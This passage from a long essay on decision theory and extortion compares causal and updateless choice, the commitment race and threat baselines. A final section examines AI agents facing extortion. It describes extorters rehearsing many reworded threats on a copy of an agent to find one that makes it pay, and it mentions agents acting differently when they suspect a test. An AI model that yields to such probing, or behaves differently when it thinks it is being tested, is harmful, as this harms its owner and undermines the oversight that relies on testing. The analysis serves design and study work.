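Some philosophers replace the coin with a distant digit of pi that the predictor does not know when he makes his offer. He asks for the money if the digit is odd. With the coin, the world in which the agent wins could have happened, but once she learns that the digit is odd, she knows that this world is mathematically impossible. To justify paying, she has to give weight to it anyway. Dai's theory allows this because its worlds can differ on mathematical facts the agent was unsure of. In functional decision theory, the answer depends on whether the agent's probability distribution P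 already includes the digit.

### How this differs from Gauthier and McClennen

Gauthier's 1994 rule and McClennen's test both compare how an agent fares by keeping a commitment with how she would have fared without it, in the situation she has actually reached. Updateless choice also counts how she would have fared in situations she knows she is not in.

| Situation | Causal decision theory | Gauthier's 1994 rule and McClennen's test | Updateless choice |
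|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Kavka's toxin, after the million arrives | Don't drink | Drink | Drink |
| One-off threat in the ransom case, q = 0.9 | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

An updateless target would also refuse the threat of 1,000 that a target following Gauthier's 1994 rule gave in to, since extorters recognised refusers 99% of the time.

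The view is closer to what Gauthier thought in the 1980s, when he held that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory closely resembles the one in *Morals by Agreement*. But Gauthier's agent first has to acquire the disposition, which leaves open Kavka's question of how a clear-headed agent could do so. An updateless agent can intend to refuse a threat without a drug, a habit or a new preference, because he expects to do the same calculation when the threat comes and to reach the same result. His difficulty is justifying that calculation.

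### Schwarz's dollar

Schwarz's published criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper include a blackmail case. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. The functional decision theorist refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who is already being blackmailed.

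Refusing is the better policy in this case only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he must mistake fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. At one mistake in 100,000, refusing loses $10 on average, so a functional decision theorist hands over the dollar like everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of calculation for a demand of $1,000 backed by a program that will publish a secret at a cost of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly takes 0.09% of refusers for payers, refusing loses $900 on average and the functional decision theorist refuses, but above 0.1% she pays. This makes the theory less reckless in practice than Schwarz's example suggests, but it doesn't answer him, since he can stipulate a blackmailer as accurate as he likes.

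Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that functional decision theorists end up with more. Schwarz objects that this depends on which people are compared. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Those who would refuse come out ahead only if one also counts the people whom the blackmailer left alone. Schwarz accepts that this second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime, but not that it settles which act is right. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgment about whether to pay the dollar from premises that the other accepts. That seems correct, and it means the case can't refute someone who is willing to accept that refusing is right.

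An agent could do badly by following functional decision theory, even over a lifetime, if someone punished it for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to what people will choose, not how they reach the choice. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist would call the problem unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. One obstacle is a game that punishes anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would. A functional decision theorist always loses this game, though others might win it.

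Schwarz's other counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, following the theory, he has children and is miserable. The example depends on treating the father's choice and the son's as outputs of the same function. The objection does not apply to the ransom case, because there the target considers only how an extorter will respond to the target's own policy.

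Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. An agent whose function outputs "refuse" has to consider what would follow if it output "pay", which is mathematically impossible, like 6,288 + 1,048 making 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, though they point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false. Schwarz answers that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so the agent could equally conclude that paying would make her rich. He suggests that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who pays, which is an ordinary possibility. This is enough for the ransom case, where the target only has to estimate how often extorters threaten payers and how often they threaten refusers.

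To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. A causal decision theorist who is too proud to submit to blackmail refuses because he prefers to, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. This is much like MacIntosh's proposal, and the changed preference is just as hard to undo if extorters become worse at recognising refusers. An updateless target would pay a new group of extorters if he learned that they were worse at this.

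### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a sharper objection in 2019. In his example, the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100 and the left-hand one is free. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the person would take the right-hand one, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying that there is a bomb in the left-hand box.

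An updateless agent takes the left-hand box and dies. Her policy of taking it even after such a note has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing her, while the opposite policy almost always costs her $100. She prefers the risk unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that this breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option will give her should take the best one.

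The policy itself is easy to defend, since people take much greater risks of death whenever they drive across town to save $100. If the person could have committed to the left-hand box before the predictor looked at her, MacAskill would presumably have wanted her to. He objects that the risk was worth taking only while the outcome was uncertain, because now that she is reading the note, she gains nothing from the cases in which she saves $100.

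Defenders also reply that anyone who found such a note should suspect a prank, or a much less reliable predictor, long before believing that she was the one exception in a trillion trillion. This is good advice, and it explains why intuitions about the example may be unreliable, but it avoids the question because MacAskill stipulates that she knows the facts. Less extreme cases raise the same question. The hitchhiker in the city and the agent who lost the toss know exactly what each option will give them, and so does a refuser whose extorter always carries out his threats. In the ransom case itself, the target may refuse and lose nothing, so refusing does not strictly break MacAskill's principle, although it is still the worse gamble.

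### A theory of what to commit to?

A more conciliatory critic accepts all these calculations. Causal and updateless theorists agree that a person benefits from being known as a refuser if extorters recognise refusers often enough, and that someone who can bind himself before the threat to refuse should do so. On this view, updateless theorists have worked out what to commit to, and causal decision theory still determines what to do if no commitment holds. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the refusal itself rational.

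Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as if one were bound, without the trouble and expense of binding oneself. They also think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They take it as a sign that causal decision theory is wrong that someone who follows it and expects to meet predictors should want to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to change in this way. Kagan's answer to Gauthier gives them some support, since a theory can be true even if it is useful to abandon it.

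The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects people who have made no commitment. The traveller stopped by a robber in a strange city had never thought about robbers, so she has no commitment to keep. If updateless choice is a theory of commitments, it doesn't apply to her and she should hand over the money. If it is a theory of what to do, she should refuse, provided that robbers generally judge people like her accurately enough.

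### What binding gives a causal decision theorist

A causal decision theorist who can bind himself gets much of the benefit of updateless choice. He considers what binding himself will cause, including its effect on extorters who judge him afterwards. So if q is 0.9, he binds himself to refuse those extorters. Before a coin toss, he also binds himself to pay the $100 if he loses, since this raises his chance of receiving $10,000.

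An agent can't influence a prediction by binding himself after it has been made. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes after examining an agent's DNA at birth. After that, a causal decision theorist would choose to take both boxes, even if she bound herself years before seeing them.

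The same thing could happen with extortion. Suppose a program will meet ten extorters, three of whom have already copied its code and used the copy to predict what it will do. A causal decision theorist that can now bind itself will commit to refusing the other seven but not those three. It loses 3 × 10 + 7 × 5 = 65 on average, compared with 100 if it could not bind itself. A program that was updateless all along would lose 50. Its advantage over the causal decision theorist depends on the copy being a good guide to its later choices. If the three extorters had only old records that revealed nothing about how it would choose, the updateless program would pay them too, just as the causal decision theorist does.

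Copies can also have difficulty cooperating with each other. In a prisoner's dilemma between perfect psychological twins, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and one who defects alone gets $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself only after she has been separated from her twin gains nothing by binding herself to cooperate, because her twin won't find out. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000. Both would have cooperated if the original had bound herself before she was copied.

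### Can causal decision theory find the best policy by itself?

A causal decision theorist might not need to bind herself if the predictor works by simulating her, because she then can't be sure that she is the real agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation. If she is, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, leaving it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, and this reasoning doesn't involve influencing the past. One LessWrong reader similarly objected to Schwarz that a person reading a blackmail letter might be merely hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could change that.

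Cooper and colleagues examine how far this approach can go in problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. They give the agent beliefs about where in the problem she might be. In the simplest case, the probability that she is in a given position is proportional to how often she should expect to occupy it. On their account, causal decision theory permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it in any single choice. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that is best in advance is always permitted.

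The ransom case shows what updateless choice achieves and where it falls short. Suppose that nine times in ten the extorter first simulates the target receiving a threat, and threatens the real target only if the simulated one pays. One time in ten, he threatens without running a simulation. Suppose also that the simulated target cares what happens to the real one.

If the target expects to refuse, the chance that he is a simulation is 0.9 when he hears a threat. If he is a simulation, refusing spares the real target an expected loss of 50. If he is real, he loses 40 more by refusing than by paying. Refusing is therefore better by 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 40 = 41. If he expects to pay, the chance that he is a simulation falls to 47%, because the real target always receives the threat and there are fewer simulated targets than real ones. A simulated refusal would now save only the 10 that the real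 target would have paid, so paying is better by about 16. Causal decision theory therefore permits both refusing, with an expected loss of 5, and paying, with an expected loss of 10. It also permits refusing at random 43% of the time, which is the worst possible policy, with an expected loss of almost 17.

Cooper and colleagues find the same thing in a prisoner's dilemma where one of two similar twins has to choose twice and forgets her first choice. Causal decision theory permits the other twin to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, the best policy in advance. But it also permits her to defect every time, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. So a causal decision theorist can consistently follow the best policy, but she needs something beyond causal decision theory to select it.

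The proofs also depend on assumptions that an extorter need not satisfy. For an exact model based on simulations, what others do must depend on the agent's policy as it would if they sampled her choices and responded to the results. More general versions require this dependence to be continuous, so that a small change in her policy never causes a sudden jump, or differentiable. An extorter who could work out exactly how likely a target is to pay, and threatened anyone above a cutoff of one half, would violate this. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will work. They also assume that choices at different moments are independent random draws, and they measure how good a policy is in advance by what one should expect on learning that the agent has it. Someone who rejects that measure would not agree that it picks out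 the best policy.

### When a causal theory is optimal

Schwarz disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about what it means for one decision theory to do better than another. Sjölander (2026) takes up this question in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education, and compares theories by the average utility that would result. He represents the population with structural equations, a standard tool in statistics, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of random factors specific to the individual.

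He proposes *personal decision theory*, in which each agent does what would cause the best result for that agent. He defines causal decision theorists as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%, and everyone knew this, all causal decision theorists would smoke, while personal decision theorists would smoke only if it benefited them.

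Sjölander proves that no theory does better than the personal theory if two conditions hold. Agents must have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and their theory must affect their utility only through what they do. A theory that made its followers miserable by causing them to introspect would violate the second condition, whatever acts it recommended.

Newcomb's problem violates it too, because the predictor may respond to an agent's theory before she acts. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would expect her to take both boxes if she followed causal rather than evidential decision theory. Sjölander finds that causal decision theory does better only if Δ is smaller than the amount in the transparent box divided by the amount that might be in the other. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, that ratio is 0.001,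 so leaving the $1,000 is worthwhile even if the predictor does only very slightly better than chance. The same comparison applies to any theory on which everybody takes one box or everybody takes both, if the predictor responds in the same way to theories that lead to the same act.

The ransom case fails the second condition for the same reason, since an extorter who detects a refuser leaves him alone before he has refused anything. Refusing does better only if it lowers the chance of a threat by more than 0.8, the same figure as the break-even recognition probability. If extorters picked targets without regard to how the targets would respond, the condition would hold and the personal theory would be optimal, so the target should pay. Sjölander's agents make one choice each and do not interact, so his model cannot include an extorter who changes his plans because he expects targets to refuse.

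## When the extorter commits as well

An updateless target refuses because extorters predict who will pay before deciding whom to threaten. But extorters can commit too, and some never make such predictions.

### Extorters whom refusal does not deter

Suppose an extorter commits to carrying out his threat whenever a target refuses. A target who refuses then loses the full 100, which raises the break-even recognition probability from 0.8 to 0.9. A policy of refusing can still be worthwhile as long as the extorter leaves known refusers alone.

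Refusing to give in does not deter an extorter who makes threats regardless of the target's policy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call such an extorter "crazy". But he may only have unusual aims, like a kidnapper who wants publicity, or he may have committed himself long ago. He may also be attacking a known refuser to frighten his other targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this can win him respect, as it does in the mafia, but it also rules out later dealings with the victim that would have benefited both.

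Let c be the share of extorters who threaten everybody and always carry out their threats. The others behave as in the original ransom case. A refuser's expected loss is then

c · H + (1 − c)(1 − q) · e · H

With q at 0.9 and e at 0.5, refusing loses 5 + 95c on average. Paying loses 10, so refusing is the better policy only if c is below 1/19. Even if the other extorters recognised every refuser, paying would be better whenever c was above 1/10.

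A target who could tell these extorters from the rest could pay them and refuse everyone else. If c were 0.2, he would lose 6 on average, compared with 10 if he paid everyone and 24 if he refused everyone. But ordinary extorters would then gain by looking undeterrable or making themselves so.

### Who commits first, and who finds out

To see what binding does for an extorter, suppose that he carries out a threat only if he has bound himself to it, and that carrying it out costs him 5, which is half of what he demands, as it was with Alice's button. The target can bind himself to refuse everyone, including extorters who are already bound. If either side learns of the other's commitment in time, it adapts to it. Otherwise it commits itself as well.

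| Who commits first | Does the other side learn in time? | What happens | Target | Extorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | The threat is empty, so the target ignores it | 0 | 0 |
| Target | Yes | The extorter makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Extorter | Yes | The target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Either | No | The target refuses and the extorter inflicts the harm | −100 | −5 |

Both sides may reasonably take the risk that leads to the last row. Suppose half of all targets have already bound themselves to refuse, and the rest would do so if the extorter took the time to check. An extorter who binds himself without checking gains 10 from each target who is not yet bound and loses 5 on each who is, for an average gain of 2.5. If he checks, he gains nothing.

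Now suppose a target believes that one extorter in twenty binds himself without checking, and the other nineteen check first. If the target binds himself to refuse, he loses 100 one time in twenty, or 5 on average. If he stays flexible, he loses 10 every time, because the extorters who check see that he will pay a bound extorter, and so bind themselves. He therefore binds himself too, and loses 100 if he meets the extorter who didn't check. His estimate is also likely to go out of date. If extorters generally do better by not checking, far more than one in twenty will stop checking, and if more than one in ten do, the target should pay.

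### The commitment race

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 and called it the commitment race. He had in mind agents who are, in effect, straightforward maximizers. They threaten others whenever they expect to gain by it, and give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. When two of them meet, each wants the other to be the one who adapts.

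The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo's "first" refers to which decision influences the other, not which is made earlier. A target who binds himself in March can still be second to an extorter who binds himself in June, if the target foresaw the extorter's decision and let it influence his own.

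The race also pushes agents to commit before thinking things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

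Standards of fairness can differ a good deal. Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could have received. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight even though both meant only to resist unfair demands.

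One objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could commit itself just by altering its own code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he'd had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

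Another objection is that one side can refuse to find out about the other's commitment. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see whether the other has thrown away his steering wheel, so the other has no reason to throw it away. But driving blindfolded is also a commitment, since it forces the other driver to adapt. Similarly, an extorter can make sure never to learn which targets refuse.

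### Why looking first can earn a worse deal

Information usually helps a decision-maker, because he can always ignore it. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why this can fail in bargaining. Alice and Bob are AI systems that each leave the bargaining to a program. Alice has registered her program on a server, where Bob can read it before he chooses his own.

If Bob reads Alice's program, he can avoid making a demand that clashes with hers. But Alice can foresee this. If Bob looked, he probably did so to adapt, so she does better by writing her program to demand more if he visited the server. Bob can expect such a clause, so he has to choose between looking, which is safe but likely to get him a worse deal, and committing blindly, which gets him a better deal if the demands happen to be compatible.

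Bob might instead choose his program blindly but have it lower its demand if it detects a clash. Alice's program can exploit this too, by demanding more from any program that would do this. Similarly, a target who plans to refuse everyone except extorters who can't back down gives extorters a reason to make themselves unable to back down.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 gains him nothing, however early he committed to it.

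The same method works on a bound extorter in the ransom case. If the target pays with a probability just under one-third, the extorter gains 10 almost a third of the time and loses 5 otherwise, for an average slightly below zero. This deters an extorter who responds to the target's policy, just as certain refusal would. Against an extorter who doesn't respond, it reduces the target's expected loss from 100 to about 70. The method fails if the extorter loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because any chance of payment then makes the threat worthwhile.

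Yudkowsky developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought we should be equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9 and the other has to accept $1, especially since it seems to favour the agent that thinks least.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably manage this, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would. Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that he couldn't resolve a structural problem, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

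DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also objects that a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones avoids conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. But an agent who adopts the policy has deliberately avoided responding to the other side's demands, so it has little reason to be sure that the other side will respond to its demands. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes the same point about extortion, where the target and the extorter face the same choice between a strategy that depends on the other's and one that doesn't.

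Agents also cannot simply learn which way of bargaining works best, because that depends on their opponents. An AI system that had mostly dealt with timid opponents would learn to be aggressive.

Yudkowsky also proposed a procedure for agents who disagree about what is fair. Instead of fighting, each makes a series of offers that are worse and worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they meet. An agent can't gain by starting with a bigger demand, and both usually end up better off than if they had fought. DiGiovanni points out that an agent who expects the other to back down may decline to take part, because the other has less reason to back down once it knows that disagreement will no longer be disastrous.

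### Updateless agents with different priors

An updateless agent chooses its policy by its prior probabilities, so it can work out at any time what it would have been best to commit to. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that this does not solve the problem of racing to commit first. Such an agent still has to decide whether its acts should depend on what it learns about an opponent. If they do, it can avoid a clash, but an opponent who foresees this can take advantage of it. The agent's prior determines whether it treats a clash or being exploited as the worse risk.

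If two updateless drivers each start out believing that most others will swerve, the best policy for each is to drive straight on, whatever it sees the other do. When they meet, each can see that the other is not swerving but keeps to its policy, and they crash. They can't avoid this by learning everything and deciding afterwards which information to use, because that decision would depend on what they had learned, and an opponent could exploit that dependence.

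Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents never need to avoid information. He argued that learning something can't harm them, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepted this but thought his own argument still held. An agent can see everything and still have decided not to let some of it affect what it does, and agents with different priors will make different choices about what to ignore.

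Soto also disputed the idea that more intelligent agents would be sure to find a solution. Greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at the board game Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be like playing against a copy, since agents that get better at finding agreements may also get better at finding ways to get a little more.

A commenter suggested that an agent should take account of the results of its own calculations but stay updateless about what it observes, so that it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that other agents might still commit before thinking, because doing so gives them an advantage. Evolution or competition might also remove agents who stake everything on their priors, just as a gambler who bets all his money each time is eventually ruined. But agents who always adapt may lose their resources to those who don't, and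 Soto did not claim to know which effect is stronger.

His argument convincingly shows that updateless agents can clash without making a mistake in reasoning. How often they would clash depends on how common such extreme priors are, which nobody knows. DiGiovanni agrees with Soto that updateless choice leaves the problem unsolved, but expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

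### Policies that stay open to some later learning

Some proposals try to keep the advantages of an updateless policy while letting an agent correct a bad prior. Macé and colleagues consider agents who commit before some important possibility has occurred to them. Their example is a game of Chicken in which a crash is ten times as bad as swerving. The ratio between H and D is the same, so the example carries over to the ransom case.

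Suppose a target believes every extorter can recognise a refuser, so he adopts a policy of refusing and expects never to be threatened. When a threat arrives, it occurs to him for the first time that some extorters might threaten refusers anyway. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and refuses. An *open-minded* one asks what probability he should have given to such extorters at the start, if he had thought of them. If the answer is above one in ten, he pays.

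This differs from ordinary learning because the idea he has just had changes his prior, but he doesn't treat the threat itself as evidence. If the answer is one in twenty, he refuses, even though he must be facing an extorter who can't be deterred, since no other kind would threaten a known refuser.

Ordinary extorters can exploit this openness. If they foresee that a threat will make the target think of the new possibility and pay, they threaten him too. In the discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the commitment race, because agents can do outrageous things to influence each other's priors. The reply was that a target who had known about undeterrable extorters from the start would also have chosen to pay. If he gives them a probability of 0.2, refusing everyone loses him 20 on average and paying loses 10, even though ordinary extorters also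 profit.

That answers the charge that the target is acting against his own interests, provided he gives the new possibility the right weight. An extorter who behaves wildly enough may get him to give it too much weight. Macé and colleagues considered a version that returns to the original policy whenever openness would lead to exploitation, but rejected it because such an agent would keep to policies he thought had been bad from the start.

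In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski changes the counterfactual mugging so that the predictor comes back every week to ask for $100 over the same lost coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

Demski considers a condition called "eventual learning", under which the agent's prior lags behind its evidence but eventually takes account of every fact. Such an agent eventually stops paying the predictor. A refuser of this kind would eventually take account of the fact that a particular gang could not be deterred, and start paying it. The drawback is that an extorter able to keep threatening would have a reason to wait, and Demski does not insist that rationality requires the condition. His main reason for openness is that an agent may be unsure which prior it ought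 to have, and should then want to find out rather than commit itself to its first guess.

Other researchers accept that clashes may happen and try to make them less harmful. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every side better off, whatever their original strategies were, without requiring them to agree on what is fair. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, agents who are transparent enough to each other can have reason to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them an outcome at least as good as the trade it likes least. In the ransom case, the target's least preferred trade would be paying 10, so he would avoid the harm but might still be extorted.

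### What counts as a threat

A target who has a policy of refusing threats needs to know what a threat is. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, says that a threat aims to change the conditions under which someone else makes a decision. It need not include the words "unless you pay". A man who admires a shop and remarks how easily such places burn down may be making a threat. But a seller who names a price also changes the conditions under which the buyer decides. A threat differs in that it leaves someone who refuses worse off than some baseline, and that baseline is hard to choose.

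One baseline is what would have happened if the other side had never made the demand. This fits ordinary robbery but works badly for extorters who bind themselves in advance. If Alice builds a machine that will destroy Bob's house on Friday unless he pays, and then tells him, the house would have been destroyed even if she had said nothing. By this baseline, her demand makes Bob better off, because he can now save the house by paying.

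Another baseline is what the other side would do if it could not influence the target. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, uses this kind of test to explain why the law sometimes forbids people to threaten lawful acts, as in blackmail. He argues that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the act would not have occurred if no threat had been possible. Alice's machine is contrived in this sense, because she would have had no reason to build it if she could not use it as a threat.

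If we applied the same test to all bargaining, we would condemn too much. Suppose a painting is worth 50 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and the owner asks for 80 and turns down an offer of 60. He would take the 60 if he could not influence the buyer, so his refusal is contrived, but most people would only call it hard bargaining.

A third possibility is to ask whether the demand is fair. Splitting the gain equally would put the price of the painting at 75, so 80 is a little greedy, and the buyer might sometimes refuse it. This baseline also explains why a thief can't dismiss his fine as extortion, even though the state imposes fines largely to influence people. But it requires an account of fairness, and two agents with different accounts can end up fighting, as the AI systems in Kokotajlo's example did.

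| Case | Would it have happened without the demand? | Would it have happened without any influence over the target? | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom case | No, so a threat | No, so a threat | No, so a threat |
| Alice's machine | Yes, so not a threat | No, so a threat | No, so a threat |
| Owner who turns down 60 | The buyer would have had no painting anyway, so not a threat | No, so a threat | Slightly unfair |
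| Fine for theft | No, so a threat | Mostly no, so a threat | Yes, so not a threat |

An extorter who knows a target's baseline, whatever it is, can look for demands that it allows. Kokotajlo considered an agent with a built-in test for exploitation, which it would apply to every action it was considering. He suggested that the test should also count any deliberate search for a loophole as exploitation. That helps only if the agent can find out about the search.

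### The researcher who found a flaw

Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw in a company's software. He says he will publish it unless the company pays him 10 to report it privately. Publication would cost the company 100. He spent 5 finding the flaw, and the attention he would get from publishing is worth 3 to him.

If he had found the flaw and made no demand, he would have published it, since publishing is worth 3 to him. So by the first baseline, he is offering the company a way to avoid a harm that was coming anyway. He would also have published if he could not influence the company at that point, so his announcement counts as a warning under Elhauge's test. But if he had known before he started that no company would ever pay him, he would not have spent 5 to gain 3, and he would have had no flaw to publish. Whether his act is contrived therefore depends on whether we imagine him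 without influence from the start or only after he has found the flaw. The company might well owe him something for useful work, but people could disagree about whether 10 is a fair fee.

An updateless company asks whether being known to refuse would have made the harm less likely, so it doesn't need to settle what to call the demand. If researchers choose which software to examine by finding out who pays, a known refuser benefits when they leave its software alone. Because publication is certain after a refusal, refusing is the better policy only if researchers recognise refusers more than nine times in ten. If this researcher examines software for pleasure and would have found the flaw anyway, the company's policy could not have stopped him, so the company should pay. The company will seldom know his motive, and a researcher who did it for the money has good reason to say that he would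 have published anyway.

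## AI agents that must refuse extortion

The company that received the security researcher's demand might leave such decisions to an AI agent, a program that reads messages and acts on its owner's behalf. Most of these agents run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can use tools such as email or a payment system. In the ransom case, a policy of refusing is better than one of paying only if the recognition probability q is above 0.8, or above 0.9 if the extorter always carries out his threats. Several features of AI agents could raise q above these levels, but they can also harm the agent's owner.

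### What an extorter can learn about an AI agent

The developer trains most of an agent's policy before anyone uses it, and the company that deploys it adds instructions, so people decide how the agent will treat extorters before any threat arrives. This avoids part of Kavka's problem, because his target could not intend to refuse when he foresaw that he would recalculate, but a developer can keep training an agent until it refuses. She can also retrain it if extorters become worse at recognising refusers. But choosing early does not itself raise q, since the extorter still has to find out what she chose. Training is also inexact, so an agent that refuses every threat she thought of may still pay when an extorter words his demand in a way she didn't anticipate.

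Thousands of copies of one agent may be working at the same time under the same policy. Anyone who hears that one copy refused learns how the others will probably behave, so q can rise much faster than it does for a person who builds a reputation one encounter at a time. The copies are like the branches of Selten's chain store, and a thousand of them could deter enough extorters in a morning to make up for the loss from one refusal. But the customer whose copy refuses bears the expected loss of 50, while the savings go to other customers. She might well prefer an agent that pays, just as the families of Italian kidnap victims preferred to pay. Copies also share their weaknesses, so a message that gets one copy to pay will probably work on the rest.

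An extorter who can buy access to the same agent can send invented threats to his own copy and see how it responds. This helps an agent that always refuses, because he sees only refusals and may look for another victim. It hurts an agent that usually refuses. If one wording in a hundred gets the agent to pay, an extorter who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, so the agent will probably pay when he sends the real threat. Rehearsal is less useful to him if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test.

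Some extorters won't check whether an agent is committed to refusing. Automated threats cost almost nothing to send, so a criminal can send them to everyone, and q is then zero even if the agent is easy to read.

Other extorters may try to find out whether an agent pays but be unable to confirm it. A company can announce that its agent never pays, but to rely on this an extorter has to know which model the company uses, what instructions it has added and whether a manager can overrule the agent. Suppose he gets each of these right 95% of the time, and a mistake about any of them leads him to take a refuser for a payer. Then q is 0.95³, or about 0.86, which is enough in the ransom case but not if he always carries out his threats. If he gets each right only 90% of the time, q falls to 0.73 and the company would do better with an agent that pays. If a manager can overrule the agent, the extorter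 can also write to the manager instead.

### Three ways to build the agent

Suppose that the agent can approve payments and a stranger demands 10. The developer could have built it to treat the demand in any of three ways:

- Weighing each case afresh. The agent compares the expected losses from paying and refusing and picks the smaller, like a straightforward maximizer.
- A large penalty. The agent makes the same comparison, but the developer has told it to count paying as an extra loss of 1,000.
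- An excluded option. The agent drops paying from its list of options before it compares the others, such as refusing, restoring files from a backup or alerting a person.

| Extorter's claim | Expected harm, as the agent estimates it | Weighing afresh | Penalty of 1,000 | Excluded option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100, believed at 50% | 50 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harm of 1,000, believed at 50% | 500 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
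| Harm of 10,000, believed at 20% | 2,000 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The penalty protects the agent against the first two claims. It fails against the third because the expected harm of 2,000 exceeds the 1,010 that the agent now attributes to paying. The extorter only had to write a larger number, without stealing more files. Once past the penalty, he can also raise his demand to almost 1,000.

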